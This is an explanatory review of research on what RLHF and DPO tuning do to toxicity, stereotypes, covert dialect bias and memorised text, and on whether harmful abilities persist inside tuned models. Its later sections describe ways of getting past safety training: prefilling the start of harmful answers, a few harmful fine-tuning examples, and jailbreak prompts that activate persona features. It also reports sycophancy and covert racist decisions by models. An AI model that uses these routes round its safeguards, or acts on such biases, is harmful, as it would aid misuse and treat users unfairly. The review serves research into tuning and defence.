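Outside researchers can't tune the base models behind the leading products, but they can tune an open base model and test it after each stage. This separates the effects of the stages better than most developers' reports do. Their results are less favourable than the developers' own. The reduction in overt toxicity seems to depend heavily on the preference data, and tuning has mostly left implicit prejudice in place.

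### General-purpose preference data

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tuned four small base models. Three were Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the fourth was Llama-7B. They used about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to each model on the chosen answers, then tuned one copy with RLHF and another with DPO. They tested the models before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after RLHF or DPO.

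| Test | What the model had to do | Average change after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Continue hostile sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts | Negligible |
| Recognising wrongdoing | Say whether a described action is morally wrong | 31% better |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement | Agreement up 150% |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to a TruthfulQA question | Accuracy down 25% |
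| Privacy | Withhold personal details that the prompt had just supplied | Leaks up 12% |

These percentages are relative to the starting scores. Toxicity rose slightly in the supervised stage and fell again with RLHF or DPO. The net change was probably within the margin of error, and it was just as small with harmless openings and when the model was instructed to be offensive.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju attribute the changes in toxicity to the preference data. Perspective API scored 5.7% of the chosen answers above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones. The next stage trains it to avoid whatever made the rejected answers worse, which was sometimes their toxicity, so this stage removed some of the toxicity learned during fine-tuning.

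That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the second stage had so little effect. If toxicity in the two answers to a prompt is independent, the figures imply that when exactly one answer was highly toxic, raters chose the other about 61% of the time. The team ran DPO with β = 0.1. A 61% preference at that setting should cut the odds of a toxic answer about 80-fold, according to the formula for the best possible result, but the actual change was far smaller.

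There are several possible reasons. In more than 91% of the pairs, the rejected answer wasn't highly toxic, so the training data contained few clear examples of what to avoid. The training conversations also differ greatly from the test prompts, which are half-sentences from web pages. The team trained the two largest models in steps 50 to 200 times smaller than those for the smallest model, so their training may have stopped far short of the optimum.

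Agreement with stereotypes rose more strikingly, from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The team measured this by asking each model whether it agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements about 24 demographic groups. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the cause is sycophancy, which data on helpfulness may encourage. The data could also be poor on stereotypes themselves. One prompt asked whether blonde people are really dumb, and neither of the two answers clearly rejected the idea.

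Sycophancy might also explain the one clear improvement. In the test of moral judgement, the models had to answer yes or no to whether each of 983 actions was wrong, and the correct answer was always yes. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on this test and the worst possible score on stereotypes. The share of wrong actions that the models failed to condemn fell from 56.8% to about 40%, which could mean better moral judgement or a greater readiness to say yes. Including some harmless actions in the test would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

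The truthfulness result differs from those of Meta and OpenAI, which reported that Llama 2 and GPT-4 did better on TruthfulQA after tuning. Those developers had better data and much larger models, and Meta's test had the model write its own answers, whereas this one was multiple choice. In the privacy test, the prompt contained several people's phone numbers and a statement that phone numbers were private, followed by a request for one of them. A model that gives the number has followed the latest request over an earlier instruction. That is a real fault, but the test doesn't measure whether the model reveals personal details memorised in pretraining.

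Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju expect similar trends in larger models. That may be right for tuning on the same kind of data, but Meta tuned Llama 2 with a large amount of dedicated safety data and saw almost no toxic output on its own test. The study is therefore good evidence that tuning on general preferences between answers doesn't reliably make a model less toxic or less prejudiced, but weaker evidence about feedback tuning aimed at those faults.

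### Preference data about toxicity

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used preference tuning specifically to reduce toxicity. They ran DPO on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one harmless in each pair. They tested the models on about 1,000 toxic prompts in 17 languages, some translated from RealToxicityPrompts and some written to draw out abuse specific to a culture. The table gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, averaged over the languages, and the perplexity of the continuations as scored by another language model. Higher perplexity means less fluent text.

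| Model | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
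| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Every model became much less toxic, including in languages that weren't in the tuning data. The larger models improved less, which the team thinks is very likely because it adjusted under 2% of their parameters but all the parameters of the two smallest models. Tuning also made the text somewhat less fluent and, especially in the larger models, less varied. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages hardly changed, though the team ran these tests on only one model.

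The transfer between languages is encouraging, because one would expect tuning to have less effect on prompts unlike the ones it covered. But the effect varied. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, perhaps because the model's internal representations of those languages line up less well with those of English. All the scores come from Perspective, which is less reliable in some languages than in English. Li, Yong and Bach also cite several studies in which training a model to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly between languages, so success in reducing toxic continuations doesn't guarantee success with other harms.

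The most obvious difference from the general-purpose study is that this one used only pairs about toxicity. Its training examples were also continuations, like the test. The team used no supervised stage that could have taught the models toxic answers, and it trained until results on held-out pairs stopped improving. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

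The focus of the data probably matters most, but it can't explain everything. Li, Yong and Bach mention a benchmark by Jain and colleagues, also from 2024, on which versions of Llama 2 tuned with large and varied preference sets were less toxic in many languages. These sets included the Anthropic data that had so little effect on the Pythia models. So general-purpose data can reduce toxicity, perhaps when there is more of it or when training goes further.

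Even after the targeted tuning, Llama 3 still produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for about one prompt in five. These prompts were deliberately toxic, and ordinary ones would presumably lead to toxic continuations less often.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Raters can recognise an insult more easily than covert bias, which is prejudice that shows in a model's associations or decisions even when the model states no prejudiced view. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for covert bias in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using a method from sociolinguistics called the matched-guise test. In this test, people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. If the content is the same, any difference in the judgements must come from the dialect.

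Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in the first version and "feel too real" in the second. The researchers put each text in a prompt that described the person who says it and ended in "tends to be". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. People who write in different dialects often write about different things too, so the researchers repeated the test with unpaired tweets, and the overall results were consistent.

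The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Since 1933, psychologists have occasionally asked Americans to pick the adjectives that best describe African Americans. The models' covert associations were more negative than the answers in any of those surveys. But when the prompt named African Americans, every model except GPT-2 gave adjectives that were more positive than those people had picked in any survey.

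The team tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't adequately explain the results. Tweets with more features of African American English also produced stronger stereotypes.

The bias carried over to decisions:

- Employment. The models were less likely to link speakers of African American English to any job at all. The jobs they linked to them least, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly need a degree, while cook, soldier and guard were among those they linked to them most.
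- Criminal convictions. The models heard that someone stood accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a tweet. They convicted 68.7% of the time if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standard American English.
- Sentencing. For a person who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in 27.7% of cases with the first dialect and 22.8% with the second.

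These trials are artificial, so the percentages are not a forecast of what would happen in a court. The jobs test is closer to real use, because companies already use AI to screen applicants, sometimes by analysing their social media posts.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which, unlike GPT-3, was trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans and with African American English, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for adjectives explicitly tied to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for adjectives tied to the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change.

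The paper's abstract is correct that human feedback widens the gap between open and covert stereotypes, but the gap grew because the open stereotypes improved. The comparison doesn't show that the covert ones got worse, though with only nine prompts for each model, it could have missed a moderate change in either direction. OpenAI didn't build the two models as a controlled pair, so they may differ in more than feedback.

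In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled version by doing the tuning themselves. They used Anthropic's preference data to tune Llama 3 8B with three methods: DPO, its variant ORPO, and RLOO, a form of RLHF. The base model linked very good and very bad traits to African American English and neutral ones to Standard American English, a less plainly negative pattern than Hofmann and colleagues had found. None of the three methods changed these covert associations much, while open bias was easier to shift. DPO also had little effect on the covert associations of a second base model, Mistral, which had looked quite different from Llama's before tuning.

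Barnhart and colleagues then trained for three times as long and tried two other preference sets, with much the same result. Translating the preference data into African American English changed the scores somewhat but not the overall pattern. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which developers normally do, made the associations harder to change. Together with the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and InstructGPT's failure to improve on tests of social bias, these results are fairly strong evidence that ordinary feedback tuning does little to reduce covert bias.

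Hofmann and colleagues think this is because people know about open racism but are much less aware of the covert kind. Common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

The reward model may also have its own bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave reward models paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. On average, the models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on the African American Language texts, and they often scored those texts below their counterparts. Tuning a language model against such a reward model could teach it to avoid the dialect, even if the raters did not intend this.

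### Newer models and side-by-side comparison

Later studies have mostly found the same bias in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same paired tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The developers had tuned all three models to be helpful and harmless. When each tweet appeared alone, the models rated the Standard American English versions better on all 12 traits, and nearly all the differences were statistically significant. Most differences were small to moderate, and the largest were in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the tweet seemed.

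Showing the two versions side by side generally increased the bias. DeepSeek-V3's average effect size (the mean difference in ratings divided by how much the differences vary) rose by 52%. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them in this way, so tests that present one text at a time may understate the bias.

Telling the model which dialect each tweet was in had mixed effects. It increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model in side-by-side comparisons, but reduced that of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated tweets separately. Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. But the two tests aren't quite the same, because Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a text, while Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group. Tuning may have trained models to produce favourable text about African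 Americans without changing how they respond to the name of a dialect.

Results for German are similar. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested linked dialect speakers to negative traits. Naming the dialect produced more bias than writing in it in 70% of the cases where the two differed significantly. The larger model was more biased in most of the significant comparisons, as Hofmann and colleagues had found for English.

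Other recent tests use different tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label 35 pairs of short texts for qualities such as toxicity and anger. Each pair had the same content in the two dialects. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three tuned models, including GPT-4o-mini, still associated African Americans with stereotypes about their upbringing. None of these studies compared a model with its own base version, so they measure what remained after tuning, not what tuning changed.

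Kondapally and colleagues also tried to fix the bias by training Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the scores it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the average disparity for about half of the traits and increased it for others. In side-by-side comparisons the results were inconsistent. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect depended on the wording and varied from run to run. Targeted training has had much less success with dialect bias than with toxic continuations, although this was only one attempt on one fairly small model.

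### Word associations

A second kind of test measures which words a model associates with each other. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. For example, the model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to put either "Ben" or "Julia" next to each one. A score of 1 means it always follows the stereotype, 0 means no preference, and −1 means it always does the opposite. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the method on seven models. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

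Tuning may make this kind of bias worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's tuned version, using 9,232 prompts about the words "black" and "white". When asked openly whether it agreed with a stereotype, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before tuning and 8.1% after. This drop is the opposite of what happened to the Pythia models, perhaps because Meta trained specifically for safety. When asked to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the model gave "black" the negative word 64.1% of the time before tuning and 91.4% after, compared with about 50% for an unbiased model.

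It is debatable how much of the second result is about race. Sun and colleagues found that the tuned model tended to treat the two words as colours when the context was unclear, and black has gloomy associations as a colour too. With names that suggest a person's race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's figure fell to 38.5%, so it leaned slightly the other way. The researchers think the model's training against prejudice takes effect only when it recognises that race is involved. This is supported by a test in which they altered the internal activity of a smaller tuned model so that it represented the words as races, and its bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

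The clearest improvement in a newer model comes from letting it reason before it answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word-association test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
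| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's drop is equivalent to following the stereotype in about 59% of pairings instead of 79%. It is the more convincing of the two large drops, because the other compares GPT-4.1 with o3, which are different models and could differ for other reasons. The changes for Gemini and Llama weren't significant. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

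Reasoning doesn't seem to weaken all associations. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage" or "illness". Reasoning produced no similar reduction. It made a large difference for race and guilt but almost none for skin tone, where the prompts used words like "dark" and "light" that have many meanings unrelated to people. These results would make sense if reasoning gives a model a chance to detect a stereotype and apply its tuning, as Sun and colleagues' explanation suggests.

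If so, tuning did teach some models a standard that they don't follow when they answer quickly. The association remains, and it reappears when the user switches reasoning off. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones reason by default more often, so typical users may now see less of this bias than the earlier studies found. The word-association test doesn't measure whether reasoning also helps with dialect.

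### Memorised text

Base models can reproduce some passages from their training text word for word, and tuning doesn't reliably prevent this. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of pretraining text, including personal details, from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already tuned with human feedback. Feedback has no obvious way to erase such text, because raters usually can't tell that a fluent paragraph is copied or that a phone number is real. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for private information, but the model may still be able to reproduce it.

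The tuning data can also be sensitive, since it may include conversations with real users. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied whether models memorise this data, mostly using Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They generated 6,554 Python programs and included them in different stages of training. They then gave the model the start of a program and checked whether it produced a near-exact copy of what came next. A copy counted only if a control model that had never trained on these programs failed to produce it, which rules out code that any competent model would guess.

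Text that the model memorised in supervised fine-tuning often remained memorised after reinforcement learning. In one test, the fine-tuned model had memorised 319 of the programs, and 43% to 47% of these were still memorised after reinforcement learning. The strength of the KL penalty made little difference to this percentage.

The strength of the penalty mattered much more in a second test, which used invented file paths containing a person's name. The fine-tuned model reproduced the right path 54.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with the strongest penalty, but 46.8% with a middling one and 12.6% with the weakest. This is as expected, since the penalty holds the model close to its starting point, including the text it had memorised. Weakening the penalty isn't a safe remedy, though. In another experiment at the weakest setting, the model ended up answering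 every prompt with the symbol that begins a Python comment.

The surviving share may be an underestimate, because Pappu and colleagues looked only at the model's most likely output, and repeated sampling can reveal copies that this misses. Since reinforcement learning left so much of the supervised data in place, it seems likely to leave a good deal of memorised pretraining text too. But the experiment didn't test pretraining data, and this inference is drawn from a small model and text it had seen recently.

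Feedback tuning added very little memorised text when the data reached the language model only through a separate reward model. The table compares three ways of using the same programs, the third of which is identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO.

| How the programs entered training | Code reproduced | File paths with names reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
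| Training the reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |

A reward model passes on only a single number for each answer, which is too little information to convey much of a program. The model being trained also memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through them. Results were similar with a larger Gemini model and with ordinary conversations instead of code.

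Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference learning for sensitive data. The comparison is imperfect because the IPO runs used two of Google's Gemma models instead of Gemini Nano-1, and they did not test DPO. Still, a gap of about twenty times for code is hard to attribute to the choice of model. A developer who switches from RLHF to a direct method to save computation may therefore cause the model to memorise user data in addition to the web data it has already memorised.

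## Whether harmful patterns remain inside the tuned model

A tuned model that rarely writes abuse may have lost the ability to do so, or it may still have the ability and seldom use it. It is hard to tell which from test scores, so some researchers have compared the internal workings of models before and after tuning. Others have trained tuned models a little further to see how quickly the old behaviour returns. The results of both methods mostly suggest that tuning suppresses harmful patterns rather than removing them, although the return of a behaviour is weaker evidence for this than people often assume.

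### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of model internals on this question, examined GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. For each token it processes, the model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer includes 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector, which determines what states of the residual stream activate it, and a value vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how active it is. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token, so a value vector can make certain words more or less likely.

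Lee and colleagues looked for neurons that promote toxic words as follows.

1. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. It was right 94% of the time on comments held back from training. The probe's weights give a direction in the space of internal states that roughly corresponds to toxicity.
2. They searched the model's 98,304 neurons for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and kept the closest 128.
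3. They checked which words these vectors promote. Several promoted mainly swear words, one promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promoted sexual terms.

Subtracting one of these vectors from the residual stream at the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The vectors therefore help produce toxic text.

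The team then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and average toxicity fell to 0.208. The weights hardly changed. Every set of weights, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. But the toxic neurons were less active. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. This offset moved the stream away from the states that activate the toxic neurons.

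To test this explanation, they made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, and the text was as fluent as before. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

The reversal is better evidence that the toxic ability remains than the similarity of the weights is. The small weight changes were enough to halve toxicity, so equally small changes might also be enough to disable an ability. The reversal shows that the toxic neurons still work, but the close match with the starting score may be partly a coincidence, because making those neurons easier to activate would presumably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

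Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widely spread because DPO, like RLHF with a KL penalty, discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. If so, these small changes inside the model would parallel the proof that unwanted answers keep a probability above zero.

### What DPO changes in larger models

Later work found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of what DPO does. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee (2024), studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They used activation patching, which here meant running the original model with chosen neurons set to their average activity after DPO. If toxicity falls as far as it does under DPO, those neurons can account for the whole effect. The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify.

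| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Patching four larger groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only about 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. DPO made slightly more than half of all neurons push the residual stream less towards toxicity, and made the others push it more. Among the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity, some promote toxic words and became less active, while others work against toxic words and became more active. Yang and colleagues split each kind by whether its activity was positive or negative before tuning, which gives the four groups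 in the table. In two models, patching these groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because the patching left out the neurons that DPO had shifted towards toxicity.

They also found that adjusting the activity of about 55% of neurons by around 1%, without changing any weights, could do as well as DPO or better. The adjustment made the model's continuations match real text somewhat less closely.

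These results correct the earlier account but support its main conclusion. Yang and colleagues also found that the weights barely changed, and they describe the model's harmful abilities as "thinly masked". They conjecture that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring the behaviour back. If a few neurons were responsible for toxicity, a developer could perhaps delete them, but it is much less clear what to delete when the change involves hundreds of thousands.

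One limitation is that the analysis treats toxicity as a single direction. When the team tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, which made it hard to sort neurons into the four groups.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence of the same kind from a much larger model. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features, on the base model of GPT-4o. In the pretraining text, one feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In the tuned chat model, the same feature responded to jailbreak prompts, especially those that try to change the assistant's character, and artificially activating it produced toxic or harmful text. This pattern from pretraining therefore still worked after OpenAI's tuning.

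Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features to their likely sources in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Activating single features in four open-weight models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction brought models that had become misaligned almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A harm filter would probably keep much of that text, since a novel with a cruel character isn't hate speech.

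### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that tuning can also be shallow in that it changes how an answer begins and leaves the rest much as it was. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Tuning can make the harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the first of these probabilities. In that case, a model that does produce the first token is as likely to complete the answer as it was before tuning.

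Tuned models open their refusals with the same few phrases. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues gave the same requests to the base model, which answered harmfully 68.6% of the time. When they started its answer with one of five stock refusals, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have evidently learned how a refusal usually continues, so tuning can make a model look safe just by teaching it to start one.

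The researchers also compared the tuned and base models' token probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the tuned models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

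Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything beyond refusing at the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the opening of an answer largely determines how it continues, so training has little effect on the later tokens, whichever tuning objective the developer uses.

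As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples to cover the missing cases. Each answers a harmful request with a refusal, but many first comply for up to 100 tokens. The researchers mixed these examples with ordinary instructions and trained Llama 2 7B chat further on the mixture. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each kind of attack succeeded.

| Attack | Original tuned model | After the extra training |
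| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to how the model samples its words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. This suggests that the shallowness came largely from gaps in the training examples, and that feedback tuning doesn't have to be so shallow. The diagnosis is less certain for abuse that nobody asked for, because these experiments are about refusing requests, and the GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues tuned had no stock refusals to begin with.

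### Whether newer tuning goes deeper

Several methods do change more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged version of DPO. Across three models, it suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. It also made the models more resistant to prompts that supply the start of a harmful answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models that reason before answering. On safety questions, their probabilities stayed far from the base model's throughout the reasoning and the answer, while on general questions they barely changed.

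A large difference from the base model doesn't always come from safety training, though. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before committing to a decision. Its unaligned comparison model, which used the same format, also differed sharply from the base model at every position. Only comparing the aligned and unaligned versions showed where safety training had an effect, which was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. In *SAVeR²*, the change on general questions was small, so format alone is less likely to explain the difference there.

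Tuning can therefore go deeper than it did in Llama 2, but it is hard to tell whether it does in the leading products, because checking requires the base model's probabilities, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but it bases this on the 2024 paper. Larger models aren't reliably safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested recent open models under attack and found that safety improved with size in the Gemma family but declined in the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model tested, ahead of much larger ones. Developers differ in how much safety training they do, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

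### Safety behaviour under further training

Customers often train a finished model a little more, for example on their own documents or style of answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can undo much of a developer's safety tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B chat on several kinds of data, then gave the models 330 requests that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share rated 5. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

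| Further training on | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B chat, before | Llama 2 7B chat, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. In some ways the results for harmless data are more worrying, because a company could weaken its model's safety without meaning to or noticing. The team suggests this may happen because the model loses its earlier tuning as it learns something new, or because the new data favors helpful answers so consistently that refusing becomes less likely. Malware and fraud were among the subjects where safety declined most.

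Adding safety examples to the new data helped only partly. When that data was Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Screening the data also has limits, because a harmless dataset contains nothing for a filter to remove.

The later paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues connects this fragility to the first few words of an answer. When they trained Llama 2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates to the weights, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the answer. They designed a form of fine-tuning that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens. In a comparable test, the model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples and 4.6% after the protected version. After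 training on a harmless summarising task, the figures were 23.4% and 3.2%, and the two models summarised almost equally well. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could adopt this method, but it offers no protection once the weights are public, because an attacker can leave it out.

These experiments used models from 2023, but researchers haven't solved the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that just 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, and proposes a way to estimate which examples are responsible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of a larger open model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, for under $200 of computing.

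### Do models revert to their pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose elasticity as a deeper cause. They argue that models resist moving away from what they learned in pretraining and tend to return to it when disturbed. Their theory treats a model as a compression of its training data. Under certain assumptions, a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the tuning set is 0.04% of the size of the pretraining corpus, the fit to the tuning data should worsen on the order of 2,500 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

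However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers tune a model after pretraining it. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on two sets of experiments.

In the first, Ji and colleagues split a tuning set into three parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The later copies had a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in a few the difference was under 1%. A simpler explanation than a pull towards pretraining is that the later copy has already trained on everything the earlier one learned from, while the earlier copy has not seen the later data. One might expect the same asymmetry in any model trained in stages.

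The second set is more persuasive. The team tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but got worse faster, and ended up less safe than the others. The results were similar when the team trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The early drop was also steeper in larger models, and in copies of one small model that had more pretraining.

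Still, unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe answers whether or not it tends to return to the base model's behaviour. A cleaner test would train the model on new data unrelated to safety and check whether its behaviour moves towards the base model's in particular. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity over all of pretraining and alignment.

The two papers mean different things by "deeper" tuning, so Ji and colleagues' result may not conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that deeper tuning lasts longer. Ji and colleagues gave the model more examples of the same kind, while Qi and colleagues trained it on new situations. More of the same safety data may not make a model more durable. Ji and colleagues say that cleaning the pretraining data would make a model easier to change permanently, but they consider it too expensive.

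### From "it came back" to "it was never removed"

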